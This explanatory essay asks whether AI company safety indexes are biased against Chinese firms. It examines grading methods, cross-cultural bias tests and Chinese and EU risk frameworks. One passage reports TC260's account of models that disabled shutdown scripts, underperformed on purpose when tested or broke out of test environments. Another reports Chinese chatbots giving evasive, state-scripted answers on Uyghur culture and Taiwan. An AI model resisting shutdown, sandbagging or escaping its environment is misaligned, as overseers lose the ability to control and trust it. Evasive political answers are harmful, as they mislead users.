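# Western-centred standards in the grading of AI companies: testing for cultural bias and correcting it

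## Who grades AI companies, and why the grades are called Western

An AI company index is a published comparison that scores or grades AI companies on a fixed set of criteria, called indicators. One indicator might be whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy, and another might be how well its model resists requests for dangerous information. Related indicators make up a domain, such as risk assessment, which graders can mark as a whole. Non-profit institutes and university research groups, most of them American or European, publish the main indexes. They have no power to inspect companies. They work mainly from what companies disclose and rely on publicity to push low scorers to improve.

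Chinese companies tend to score low, perhaps because they take fewer precautions than their American rivals, or because the people who wrote the criteria had American companies in mind. Both explanations could be true, and separating them requires some knowledge of how the grades are assigned.

### How the two main indexes work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broader of the two. The institute is an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from AI. It has published four editions since late 2024, and in early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed the Summer 2026 edition on its home page as the current one. That edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

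- Risk assessment (six indicators) concerns the tests a company runs, or lets outsiders run, for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks.
- Current harms (nine) takes in results on public safety benchmarks, user privacy, recorded incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (four) concerns one kind of company document, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.
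- Existential safety (four) concerns plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) covers technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and the company's stance on regulation.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports and outside test results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply. The staff then sorted the evidence by indicator into grading sheets, added a short summary of Chinese law, and passed the sheets to seven outside reviewers. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for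 the indicators within a domain, so reviewers decided which mattered most.

The letters follow the scale that American schools and universities use, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

This last step makes every domain count for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of a company's overall score, while the four indicators that rest on safety benchmarks would together make up about 7%. Reviewers can weigh the indicators differently, but the layout gives company procedures a large share of the grade.

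| Company | Home country | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (American owner) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

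A company gets a letter grade only if its average reaches that letter's value. xAI averaged 0.65, below the 0.7 needed for a D-, and failed. OpenAI fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its grade is a C in the institute's score table, although it appears as a C+ in the text beside the table. The Chinese companies came fifth, sixth and eighth, but an American company ranks below two of them and a French one below all three. Nine scores are too few for the ranking alone to settle whether nationality matters.

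The other main index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), measures only openness. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The researchers asked companies to fill in a report, and most did. For six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, the researchers collected the information themselves and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed.

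The average score in December 2025 was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. The two lowest scores, 14 each, went to xAI and Midjourney, both American, but the nine American companies still did better on average than the four others. Stanford CRFM traced the difference to disclosures about how people use a model after release, what effects it has, and how the company answers for them. A low score means that a company disclosed little. Because the index does not measure whether a company's models are dangerous, the two indexes are not interchangeable.

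### Where the complaint comes from

The most quotable statement of the complaint came from a grader, the Future of Life Institute. In July 2025 its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave failing grades to both of the Chinese companies it then covered, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) with 0.62 and DeepSeek with 0.37. In a note on the result, the institute explained that its criteria reward openness and self-governance, both of which are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". Self-governance means safety rules that a company writes, publishes and applies to itself without being legally required to. The institute added that China already regulated advanced AI, so Chinese companies had less need of such rules, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom had not yet passed a comparable law.

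In its limitations section, the institute described its own method as "rather Western-centric". It warned that the method might lower both Chinese companies' scores, that language barriers might have affected its reading of non-English sources, and that several indicators had limited applicability to companies working under such different conditions.

The institute was candid to publish this next to its own grades, but it was also imprecise. It did not estimate how many points any company had lost because of the problem, and it did not separate two explanations that have different consequences. If Chinese law already forces a company to do what an American company does voluntarily, the grade should arguably be higher, because the protection exists and the grader has missed it. Business culture that merely discourages disclosure gives no such reason to raise the grade, since there may be nothing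 in place of the missing safeguard.

In February 2026, *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, quoted industry insiders as saying that Chinese companies were reducing the risks of AI in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens. Insiders have an obvious interest in saying so, and at least one disagrees. Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said on a podcast that the race to catch up with the United States had crowded out safety work, with most computing power going to training, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*, which is a weak source because it is an AI-assisted retelling.

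At least one company outside China objects too. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that customers can run the models themselves and add the controls they need. Like the Chinese companies, it is in effect objecting that the graders have a different kind of company in mind.

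The opposing view is that one absolute standard should apply to every company, and the institute shares it. In both the 2025 and the 2026 editions, it told reviewers to grade against absolute standards, with the same expectations "regardless of company size or geography". The argument for this is strong, because a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous wherever its developer is based, and anyone can download a model with open weights. A grader who expected less of Chinese companies would mislead the people who rely on the grades, including Chinese users.

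By 2026 the institute was leaning further towards this position. Its new section on limitations has no passage on Western-centred methods, although it still mentions making companies under different legal systems easier to compare. One of the main findings is that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", since one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. The institute also faulted all three Chinese companies, in identical words, for leaving the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity".

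The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an absolute standard sets how much protection a company must provide but not what form it must take. The most reasonable version of the complaint is about the form.

### What "Western" can mean

People who call the grades Western may be referring to who makes them, the assumptions about company governance built into the criteria, or the political values behind them. These are separate charges, and the evidence for each is different.

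Six of the seven reviewers for the Summer 2026 edition work in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. The seventh, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University of China and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. An index's Western origin may explain how a blind spot arose, but it does not prove that there is one, because an indicator drafted in California can still cover something that every company needs.

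The charge about self-governance is more serious because it concerns what earns points. All four indicators in the safety frameworks domain concern a document that a company writes for itself. The whistleblowing indicators depend on a company policy, and several of the information-sharing indicators depend on voluntary pledges. One of those pledges is to take part in the reporting scheme of the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. A company that answers mainly to a regulator will have fewer such documents and pledges to show.

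However, "American" would describe this model better than "Western". The European Union regulates AI by law, and its leading AI company, which has no published safety framework, came last. The United States is also changing, and the institute now gives its reviewers a list of relevant provisions from laws in California, New York and Illinois.

There is also good evidence that Chinese companies accept much of the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared a set of safety commitments by Chinese companies with the Seoul Commitments, which leading developers from several countries made at a 2024 summit. In both, companies use similar language to promise red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), openness about what the most advanced models can and cannot do, and internal structures to look after security. Zhipu also signed the Seoul Commitments. In July 2025 the Future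 of Life Institute was still asking the company to publish the safety framework it had promised there, and a year later the institute again found none. It is hard to call that part of the grade a foreign imposition, because Zhipu had agreed to the norm.

The last charge is that the criteria express liberal political values, such as privacy, free speech and the right to dissent. The two sides do differ on this. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in March 2025. It argued that the standards, though labelled AI safety, turn the Communist Party's control of information into technical rules, and that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, the regulator may consider a model safe for refusing to discuss a forbidden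 political subject, while a liberal reader may consider that refusal a harm.

An evaluator who gave full credit for every Chinese safety rule would therefore reward censorship. But this disagreement affects only a small share of the 37 indicators, mainly those on privacy and whistleblowers. Most of the others concern weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the quality of a company's testing, and on these a liberal and a Chinese official could want the same result.

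Worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is also called Western. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and "distinctly Western" to many in China. It contrasted Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that humans cannot stop with a likely response in Beijing, which would be to pull the plug, cut off the internet and detain the people responsible. In DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech by Xi Jinping, a contributor discussed an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal. The contributor read it as leaning towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power, whereas Western debate stresses the existential risk from superintelligence.

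These are differences of emphasis about whether an advanced system could escape its operators, which is a question of fact with the same answer in every country. Grading on this point has not singled out Chinese companies either. In the existential safety domain, Meta, xAI and Mistral received an F along with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and no company did better than a D+. A reader who thinks the fear is exaggerated disagrees with the whole domain. Axios noted that several members of the panel are known for their concern about advanced AI, which is a reason to examine their opinions more than their nationality.

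### Biased scores and deserved ones

The safety bar is the level of protection against harm that a company must reach to earn a given grade. A low score is deserved if the company falls short of the bar. A score is biased if the company reaches the bar but gets a lower grade because the indicator covers only one form of protection or the graders looked for evidence in the wrong place. Correcting the bias means accepting other forms of protection, or looking elsewhere for evidence, without changing the bar. Adding points because a company comes from a country where few companies publish anything would lower the bar.

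Suppose two companies test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and each holds the model back until it passes. One publishes the results, and the other gives them only to a regulator. If graders count only published results, the second company gets a biased safety score, though perhaps not a wholly biased one, because publication is itself a protection that lets outsiders find mistakes in the test. If the second company had never run the test, it would get the same low score and deserve it. The two cases look alike from outside. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this, writing that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice.

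The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report. The firm found a published safety result that it could match to the particular model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine had such a result at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, though the companies may have run tests in private.

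These figures show a serious lack of openness and justify a low mark on a transparency index, whatever testing the companies did in private. They are much weaker evidence about safety. They would support a low safety grade only if the private tests did not take place or were poor, and a count of publications cannot establish either. Because the count covers only Chinese releases, it also doesn't show how far American companies are ahead.

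A company's later conduct sometimes helps to sort the cases. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk, six months after the cutoff for the evidence behind its F in safety frameworks. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sorts unreleased models into three tiers by how their abilities compare with those of the strongest existing models. A committee of at least seven members must approve the release of weights for any model in the upper two tiers, and DeepSeek will not go ahead if an assessment finds the risks unacceptable.

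Graders would recognise this as a safety framework, and a Chinese company with open weights produced it, so neither Chinese law nor an open-weight business prevents a company from producing one. Yicai Global reports that the committee is new, which suggests that at least part of what the reviewers found missing in June was in fact missing, and that DeepSeek deserved at least some of its low grade.

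## Deciding which criteria hold everywhere and which may vary

American and Chinese readers would both agree that DeepSeek's policy filled a gap. Other low marks are harder to interpret, because the missing item may be only one of several ways to protect people. An evaluator therefore has to sort the criteria into three kinds before scoring any company. Some criteria describe a required result, which must hold wherever a company has its headquarters. For example, its model must not teach a stranger to make nerve gas. Others describe a means, which helps bring about a required result but could be replaced by another arrangement. The rest express a local value, which each community may settle for itself.

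### A sorting test from business ethics

Companies with foreign branches faced this problem long before AI. Their managers had to work out which of their habits were moral requirements and which were just American customs. In 1994 the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee proposed that a few principles, which they called hypernorms, are so basic to human life that people can judge all other norms by them. Within those limits, they argued, each community has "moral free space" to make its own rules.

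For Donaldson and Dunfee, a community's norm carries weight only if its members consent to it and are free to object or leave. Local norms can settle a matter only if it does not seriously harm outsiders. If laws, religions, international bodies and industry standards from different places support the same principle, they argued, a manager should presume that it is a hypernorm, or universal principle, until someone shows otherwise.

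In a 1996 article for managers, Donaldson distinguished two reasons why practices differ between countries. In a conflict of relative development, one country is poorer or at an earlier stage, and the manager should ask whether people at home would accept the practice if their country were at that stage. In a conflict of cultural tradition, the difference would remain even if both countries were equally rich. The manager may then follow the local practice only if business there is impossible without it and it violates no core human value. Lavish gifts between business partners in Japan can pass this test.

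Chinese AI companies could cite either kind of conflict. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the science of measuring AI safety as immature everywhere and China's system for evaluating the most advanced models as behind the American one. A company might use this to justify limited testing. Donaldson's question has some force for a factory that pollutes only its own city, since the residents also get the jobs, but much less for a model that anyone in the world can download.

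Secrecy about test results looks more like a tradition, and the excuse is weak here too, because DeepSeek has published a risk policy and is still in business. But Donaldson was writing for a visitor deciding whether to join in a local practice. An outsider who grades the locals is in a different position, and cannot conclude that a company must publish something just because it could.

For an index, this reduces to two questions about each indicator. The first is whether people abroad could come to serious harm, or anyone would lose a basic right, if no company provided the result the indicator is meant to secure. If not, the indicator measures a local value. If so, the result is required, and the second question is whether a company could secure it in another way. The table applies both questions to eight things that the Future of Life Institute grades.

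| What the institute grades | Group | What must hold everywhere | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Required result | Before release, the company knows whether the model can help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Who runs the tests |
| Resistance to dangerous requests | Required result | The model does not give the help | The technical method |
| Published safety framework | Means | The company decides in advance what it will do about a dangerous ability, and does it | Company document, licence condition or official standard |
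| Pledge to pause | Means | Somebody can and will stop a release that is too dangerous | Pledge, committee vote or government order |
| Whistleblowing policy | Means | Staff who see a danger can safely tell someone able to act | Company channel, public hotline or statute |
| Joining the G7 reporting scheme | Means | News of a serious incident reaches those who can limit the damage, including abroad | Which scheme carries the news |
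| Watermarking | Means | People can find out that a realistic image or recording is synthetic | Hidden mark or visible label |
| Public stance on regulation | Mostly local value | The company does not work to defeat basic protections | Whether companies campaign in public at all |

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already accept some substitutes for a published safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks though neither had published one, and the institute attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. It said the same of DeepSeek, which operates under the same law but received an F.

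An index should not treat a pledge to pause as a result in itself, because the pledge is only a means of holding back an unsafe model. The institute criticised four American developers for weakening their promises to stop unilaterally if a model approached a danger line, and it advised Anthropic to restore its own. But governments disagree with the institute about pausing. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for an American think tank, that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposed slowdown as "fearmongering", while President Trump denounced attempts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". A company in either country may reasonably doubt that a unilateral pause would help. It still needs some way to hold back a model that it cannot make safe, and an index can require that without taking a position on pledges.

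Military work fits none of the groups neatly. Views on whether a company owes help to its country's armed forces or should refuse it seem to reflect local values, but the weapons usually hit people who live elsewhere. Under Donaldson and Dunfee's condition on outside effects, the home country's opinion therefore cannot settle the question. An evaluator could require every company to have controls on lethal use and leave open whether a company should have military customers.

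### Why the safety bar cannot depend on nationality

The table assumes that some results are compulsory in every country. The argument for this, and for leaving the means open, has six steps:

1. The worst harms from an advanced model, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on power grids, could reach people in many countries.
2. Most of those people have no say in the laws of the developer's home country and cannot opt out of the risk.
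3. A community may choose its own level of protection only where the risk falls on its own members.
4. So the level of protection against these harms cannot depend on where the developer sits.
5. The level of protection depends on how likely and how severe the harm remains once the safeguards are working, and different safeguards can reduce it equally well.
6. So an evaluator should demand the same result from every company and accept any means that achieves it.

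Chinese officials accept the opening premise. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, describes the new risks as global and disruptive. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, cites experts' view that such risks often cross regions and industries and that no party can cope with them alone. However, the premise holds only for sufficiently capable models. A small model that cannot help anyone build a weapon already provides the required protection without safeguards, so a fair grader would ask less of its developer, whatever the developer's nationality.

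The argument depends mostly on step 3. A critic could say that countries gain unequally from AI, and that a country with more to gain may reasonably accept more danger. It may accept that danger for its own citizens, but not for people elsewhere who share the danger and get little of the benefit. The same reasoning applies to American developers, whose models could harm people in China who have no vote in American elections.

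The argument leaves open who should set the standard. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) claims that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. That is a fair demand if one standard is to bind everyone, and an American non-profit that sets the level alone has less authority than a body in which all the countries at risk have a voice. But the demand is about how the standard is set, and it gives no reason to hold Chinese companies to a lower one in the meantime.

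The move from step 5 to step 6 is easier to dispute. Under step 6, a company that shows its test results only to a competent and strict regulator is rated the same as one that publishes them. Someone who values public accountability will object that people have a right to know how others are managing a risk to their lives, even if knowing makes them no safer. On this view, publication is part of the required result, and no private arrangement can replace it. The point about borders strengthens the objection. A Brazilian who could die in an epidemic that a Chinese or American model helped to start cannot question the regulator in Beijing or Washington, or see the confidential report it receives.

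The best reply is that accountability matters but doesn't have to take the form of one company document. The Brazilian is owed good reason to believe that somebody independent has checked the model and would have raised the alarm. A published summary could provide that, and so could a foreign testing body with access to the model. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, the chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety has proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Full publication also carries a risk, since the details of a biological-weapons test could help an attacker.

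Chinese policy also includes outside scrutiny. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists public supervision alongside government regulation and industry self-discipline, and it criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules. 央广网 quotes an official researcher who describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Public supervision means less where the ruling party controls the press, but Chinese companies cannot easily claim that independent checking is only a Western idea.

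Chinese developers also point to a different kind of openness. They have promoted open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Anyone with the weights can run tests that the developer never ran, but can also remove the safeguards, and TC260 adds that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

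The reply is a good argument against requiring a particular document, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. People in other countries need at least enough public evidence to tell whether anyone tested the model, who did it and roughly what they found. That minimum should be one of the required results. Anything beyond it, such as the length of the report or the publication of internal procedures, is better scored separately as transparency, so that a company with good protection and poor disclosure gets a high mark for protection and a low one for transparency.

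### Whether both sides recognise the same dangers

If only Western institutions worried about engineered weapons and runaway systems, the required results would seem to reflect one region's concerns. Official lists of risks allow a rough check of the kind Donaldson and Dunfee proposed. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act, names four risks that the makers of the most advanced models must always assess. The closest Chinese counterpart is TC260's framework, which the committee has revised every September since 2024.

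| Risk | EU Code of Practice | TC260's frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (2.0) |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Models that deceive testers, hide abilities, refuse instructions or seize access (3.0) |
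| Cyberattacks | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Attack skills in more hands, and attacks that AI agents start by themselves (3.0) |
| Manipulation | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or key decision-makers | Emotional dependence on, and manipulation by, robots and other embodied AI (3.0) |

The overlap is close on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 warns that terrorists might acquire weapons knowledge through AI and proposes keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data. It also recommends circuit breakers for extreme situations and human control over final decisions. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* finds some of the same scenarios behind both TC260's concerns and Anthropic's safety policy,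 including help with weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves without permission.

Framework 3.0 goes further on loss of control, and much of what it says resembles what American safety researchers write. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of its development.

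The lists differ on manipulation. The European drafters were thinking of AI that deceives a population. The closest Chinese concern is political, and Lee finds it in a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.

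Chinese testers have started to include extreme risks too. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark. AI Safety in China reports that the new version covers model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, though the tests announced for the first half of the year included only some of these areas.

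Naming a risk is easier than acting on it. TC260's framework is not mandatory, although a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and expect control of political content to remain the top priority. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly advanced AI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. According to Lee, the Chinese officials and scientists who worry most about extreme risks appear to have much less power than the security and industrial ministries.

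Recognition of a danger is enough to justify applying a criterion everywhere, even if people disagree about how urgent the danger is. A Chinese company marked down for not testing whether its model can help with a weapon cannot say that the danger is a Western invention, because China's own standards committee has described it. People in both Washington and Beijing still dispute its urgency. That dispute could affect how much weight an index gives a domain, but it doesn't justify different requirements in different countries.

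### Political control as a meaning of safety

Lee points out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the same ambiguity is found throughout official policy. When Framework 2.0 appeared, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that it guarded a single bottom line made up of national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily. An evaluator who wants to respect Chinese standards must decide how to treat the parts of that bottom line that protect the government from its citizens.

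The Chinese internet regulator's standards of March 2025 list 31 main risks that a generative AI service must guard against. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. An organisation central to drafting the standards helped write one set of sample questions, which tests whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of terrorism. A company cannot legally launch a model in China without registering it with the regulator and meeting these standards.

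China Media Project then questioned three chatbots from companies that had signed China's AI safety pledge or helped to draft the standards. It asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and replied with stock statements about the government's efforts to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some programmes and praised official initiatives. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that there was no such process.

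The test was small, with only two questions, and the researchers reported no comparison with chatbots from other countries. The answers still show that the political rules have effects outside China. The researchers asked their question in English and reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, which suggests that the restriction is in the model itself and not just in a filter on the company's Chinese service.

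Chinese law requires political control of chatbots, but the control still fails Donaldson's test for conflicts of tradition. The test allows a practice only if a company cannot operate locally without it and it violates no core human value. The control meets the first condition, because a company cannot legally run a chatbot in China without it. It fails the second, since Donaldson had already listed freedom of speech among the fundamental international rights in a 1989 book. A defender of local norms could argue that the control falls within moral free space, because the companies have no choice and outsiders should not impose their ideas about speech. But under the theory Donaldson wrote with Dunfee, a local norm counts only if people are free to object to it, and censorship suppresses the objections that would show whether they consent.

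These arguments will not persuade someone who denies that free speech is a universal right, but an evaluator has a simpler reason to withhold credit. Refusing to discuss Taiwan does nothing to stop an epidemic or a cyberattack, so a grader should neither give nor deduct points for it in a domain about catastrophic harm. Scoring it this way implies no judgement on Chinese politics. If an index also covers free expression, political control belongs under that heading, with a note that the law leaves the company little choice.

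Some critics would go further and treat control of information itself as a developing catastrophe. China Media Project cites a safety strategist who says one of AI's gravest dangers is that it could give authoritarian governments the power to manipulate information and shape public opinion. Evasive answers about Uyghur culture are weak evidence of harm on that scale, but they are a reason not to treat censorship as a harmless local custom.

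Rules that mix the two kinds of safety are awkward to grade. "Promoting terrorism and extremism", for example, is near the top of the Chinese list of violations. Questions under that heading might test whether a model will explain how to build a bomb, and a company should get full credit for passing those. But they might instead test whether the model recognises a piece of public art as subversive, which should earn no credit. A grader has to read the questions to find out which they test, and the same is true of Western benchmarks. If a Western benchmark marks a model down for crude jokes as well as for bomb recipes, part of the score measures conformity to American manners, and a Chinese company could fairly object to losing points for the jokes.

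## Testing an index for bias with its own numbers

Long ago, when psychologists began giving the same intelligence and personality tests in different countries, they found that a test can partly measure local manners. *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (Van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) defines bias as a difference in scores that does not correspond to a difference in what the test is meant to measure. It gives the example of a geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. If the test is meant to measure general knowledge of geography, the question favours pupils in central Europe over pupils in Australia, though it would be fair if the aim were only to find out who knows that fact.

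Likewise, an indicator for published safety frameworks measures safety fairly only if equally safe companies are equally likely to publish one.

### Three kinds of bias

Construct bias occurs when what is being measured takes different forms in different places, so that one definition misses part of it. Western intelligence tests mainly test reasoning, memory and acquired knowledge, although people in many other societies give more weight to social skill. An index of AI companies has this problem if "accountability" means a board and a whistleblowing policy in one country and mostly dealings with a regulator in another. Van de Vijver and Tanzer's simplest remedy is to compare only the part both places share and admit that the measure is incomplete.

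Method bias comes from how testers gather or judge the evidence. In one experiment, Scottish and Zambian children sorted toy animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better at sorting photographs of the same toys. In another, British children copied patterns better with pencil and paper, and Zambian children did better with iron wire, which many Zambian boys use to make models. An evaluator who relies on English documents or a voluntary survey may similarly favour companies that are used to publishing in English or answering such surveys. Method bias usually shifts all of a group's scores together, which makes it hard to distinguish from a real difference.

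A single indicator has item bias if it is harder to satisfy for some companies than for others that are equally safe. The standard test is to match people from two groups who have the same total score and compare their results on one item. If the item is fair, they should do equally well on it. Van de Vijver and Tanzer describe the procedure for a six-question test taken by 1,000 people in each of two cultures. The analyst drops everyone who got all or none of the questions right, sorts the rest by total score, and looks for a question that people from one culture find harder at all or most score levels.

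They also stress that a test can be called biased only with respect to a particular comparison. An index could be fair when comparing Anthropic with OpenAI but unfair when comparing Anthropic with Alibaba.

### How large the regional gap is

In the Summer 2026 edition of the safety index, the five American-owned companies average 1.78 (8.92 points divided by five) and the three Chinese companies average 0.74 (2.22 divided by three). The gap is 1.04 points, or about one letter grade.

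With so few companies, a gap of this size could arise by chance. A permutation test measures how easily. If nationality had nothing to do with the scores, any three of the eight companies could just as well have been the Chinese ones. There are 56 ways to choose three companies from eight, and only three of them give an average of 0.74 or less:

- DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba Cloud (0.66)
- DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai (0.67)
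- DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the real Chinese group (0.74)

Three out of 56 is 5.4%. An analyst who had no reason to expect the Chinese companies to score lower should also count the two groupings that are equally extreme in the other direction, which raises the figure to 9%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. The test can't give much stronger evidence with only eight companies. Even if the Chinese companies had taken the bottom three places, the figure would have been one in 56, or 1.8%.

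The calculation leaves out Mistral, which is French. If Mistral joins the American companies to make a Western group of six, ten of the 84 possible groupings, or 12%, are as low as the Chinese one. If it joins the Chinese companies instead, the non-American group averages 0.64, and only three of 126 possible groupings, or 2%, are as low. The scores therefore separate American companies from the rest more clearly than they separate Western companies from Chinese ones. The 2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from trying several splits after seeing the scores.

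The Future of Life Institute's previous edition, published in December 2025, gives a similar result. The same five American-owned companies averaged 1.87 and the Chinese ones 1.04, and two of the 56 groupings averaged as low. This is weak confirmation, since both editions covered the same companies and shared most of their indicators and reviewers.

In both editions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the gap between American and Chinese companies. The other American companies, Meta and xAI, averaged 1.14 in December, against 1.04 for the Chinese companies, and 0.99 against 0.74 in the summer. A theory of the gap therefore has to explain why three American companies scored so far above all the others, including Meta and xAI.

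Changes in scores between editions also help test for bias. Van de Vijver and Tanzer compare some biased tests to the Kelvin and Celsius scales, which have the same unit but different zero points. Readings on the two scales are not directly comparable, but changes are. Likewise, if Western-centred criteria lowered every Chinese company's score by the same number of points, changes in the Chinese and American averages should still be comparable. The American average fell by 0.08 and the Chinese average by 0.30, so a fixed penalty alone cannot explain the larger Chinese drop.

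The two indicators the institute added in 2026 don't explain the fall either, because both are in the current harms domain, where the Chinese companies' letter grades rose slightly on average. Their grades fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The companies may have done less, or the reviewers may have expected more as models became more capable. Two members also left the panel and one joined.

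### Where the gap arises

The institute publishes letter grades for the six domains but not the numbers behind them, so converting the letters back into points gives only a rough comparison. The table's last column shows how far the true gap could differ from the estimate because of rounding.

| Domain, Summer 2026 | Five American-owned companies | Three Chinese companies | Gap | Possible range |
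|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 | -0.2 to 0.5 |

The ranges matter because letters understate scores, especially low ones. The ranges rest on the assumption that the institute rounds domain grades down, as it does overall grades, so an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the width of any other band. Z.ai's six letters average 0.57 against a published score of 0.88, while Anthropic's average 2.55 against 2.66. Nine of the Chinese companies' 18 domain grades are Fs, compared with four of the American companies' 30, so comparing letters exaggerates the gap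 between the two groups.

Rounding cannot explain the main pattern, because even the largest possible gap in current harms is smaller than the smallest possible gap in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance or information sharing. The current harms domain also depends least on what a company writes about itself, because the Future of Life Institute designed it to cover demonstrated outcomes, such as benchmark results.

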